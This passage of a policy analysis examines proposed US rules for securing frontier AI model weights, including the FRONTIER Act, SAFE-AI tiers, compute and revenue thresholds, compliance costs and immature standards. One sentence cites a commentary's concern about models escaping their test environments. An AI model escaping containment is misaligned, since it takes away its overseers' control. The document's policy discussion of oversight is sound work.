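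As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November, Trahan published a revised outline that would let stricter state laws stand, though without new bill text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Pending bills do not carry over to a new Congress, so sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The White House has already opposed a Utah bill on frontier AI as "unfixable", and the bill then died in the state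 senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

### Whether computing power should set the tiers

SAFE-AI, the FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53 all use 10^26 training operations as a threshold. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and an inspector can check it against the chips and time used. A model's capabilities can be tested only after its weights exist, when they could already be stolen.

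Compute thresholds can miss dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act counts the operations used to train and later modify a model, but does not mention those used to train a stronger model whose outputs it learned from. Training methods also improve. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, a capability that takes 4 × 10^26 operations now would take 5 × 10^25 in three years, and a new model with that capability would be in SAFE-AI's Tier 2 instead of Tier 1. This would do little harm if equally capable models were public by then, but great harm otherwise.

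SAFE-AI's board would set the thresholds, so it could lower them. The official in charge of the FRONTIER Act could only raise its thresholds, so Congress would have to pass a new law to cover efficient but dangerous models.

The tiers also cover models that hardly need protection. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, so a model of that size would be in Tier 2 and need a yearly audit. Even more strangely, Tier 3 would require a university that trained a small general-purpose model to certify baseline controls at about SL3, a level that most frontier developers were only moving towards in 2025. Mitch and colleagues probably did not intend this, and an exemption like the EU Code's for models weaker than public ones would remove most of the problem.

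Thresholds based on money create different gaps. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If an operator offers such a system to others, the bill would apply only if the operator had also earned at least $500 million from it the year before. The bill concerns shutting systems down, but a weight-security law with the same test would miss a new commercial model until it had earned that much in a year.

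Under CFATS, DHS used chemical quantities more sensibly, as a first filter before it assessed each site. A regulator of weights could likewise use computing power to decide who must register, then assign tiers based on capability tests.

### Cost, speed and competition

The main drawback of strict security is that researchers work more slowly when they cannot freely access the weights. Mitch and colleagues warn that this delay could help foreign developers, such as those in China, who may not face similar rules. Stolen weights would also help those developers.

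Suppose strict rules delay an American developer by one month a year, and a theft would erase a seven-month lead. Counting only the lead, the rules are worthwhile if they cut the yearly chance of theft by more than about 14 percentage points. That is a large reduction to expect from rules whose effect nobody has measured. If the delay is one week, the required cut is about 3 points. Counting harm to the public would lower both figures. Whether strict rules are worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how much particular measures slow work down, which developers know much better than legislators.

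Broader cost estimates are little help. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that is tax revenue the group expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, not weight security, and Broadband Breakfast notes that it relies on the group's own assumptions. In the chemical programme, the government's forecast was too high.

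Small companies have more reason to object. Mitch and colleagues report that many businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, see the security rules for American defence contractors as a significant barrier. They often have no security team, and they must keep paying after the initial expense for upgrades, revised plans, assessments and training. Some have given up defence work or never sought it. The government has responded with free advice and training.

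The same could happen in AI, because much of the cost of security does not depend on a company's size. A programme costing $200 million a year would take 1 percent of revenue from a developer that earns $20 billion and 20 percent from one that earns $1 billion.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors tried to avoid this by limiting the bill's framework and audit rules to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill focuses on a "handful of companies". The thresholds protect most start-ups, but a developer that trained a dangerous model for less than $1 billion would have to report a theft and would have no duty under the bill to prevent one.

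### Box-ticking, expertise and ageing standards

Mitch and colleagues think that companies are more likely to treat security as a checklist under government-led rules, and that an industry scheme might win more genuine commitment. Their own cases only partly support this, since the certificates issued to insecure payment-card firms came from an industry scheme. Testing a company's actual security is a better safeguard, because a company cannot pass a competent penetration test through paperwork alone.

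Badly drafted reporting duties can also produce paperwork. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, raises the concern that every model that escapes its test environment would trigger a federal report within 72 hours. Rules on weight security could create the same problem if "unauthorized access" included access by an engineer whose permission had expired the day before. SAFE-AI reduces the problem by putting minor incidents in the quarterly report.

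Regulators may also lack the skill or staff to judge plans. The federal cloud programme took so long to approve providers that some agencies used unapproved services. But there are far fewer frontier developers than cloud providers, and SAFE-AI would borrow testers from agencies that already have them. Borrowing them depends on those agencies keeping their staff, and CISA has recently made deep cuts to its chemical security team.

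The FRONTIER Act would rely on licensed private verifiers, who would have to show they are independent of the AI industry. GAO would report on their independence every year. But each developer would choose and pay the firm that judged it, which would create some of the same conflict of interest that arises when the nuclear industry hires the mock attackers who test its security.

There are also few detailed standards yet to write into a rule. Mitch and colleagues compared RAND's 126 measures for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards and guidance, and found no detailed standard for several important measures, including monitoring of access to weights and confidential computing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes many federal technical standards, develops them through slow consultation. It has begun publishing early drafts to save time, but a hasty standard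 can lock in a poor method.

The FRONTIER Act would give its new official 180 days to write minimum requirements, which would be reviewed every year. The yearly review is a good way to avoid repeating the mistake made under CFATS, whose guidance went unrevised for more than a decade. Six months is probably too short to fill the gaps that RAND found, so the first version would have to specify the required results and let developers choose the methods.

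### Acting before anyone has shown harm

A sceptic can say that nobody is known to have caused a disaster with stolen weights. Mitch and colleagues accept that AI, unlike nuclear energy or electric power, has little precedent for a security lapse causing serious harm to society. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called fears of such threats "preposterously ridiculous".

Experts who take catastrophic risks seriously can still doubt that regulation will work. In early 2025, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar surveyed 24 American specialists about 11 kinds of legal and policy measures and found limited optimism overall (*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 2026).

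Governments sometimes act before a disaster, as Congress did when it created the chemical security programme. Waiting for a theft before requiring security works badly for model weights, because a spy may never reveal the theft and nobody can recover the copy.

Still, the case for a mandate is much stronger once a test shows that a particular model helps attackers substantially more than public models do. A developer that had just reported such a result would struggle to argue that the danger was speculative. Without such a result, legislators would be imposing SL4's costs based on a forecast.
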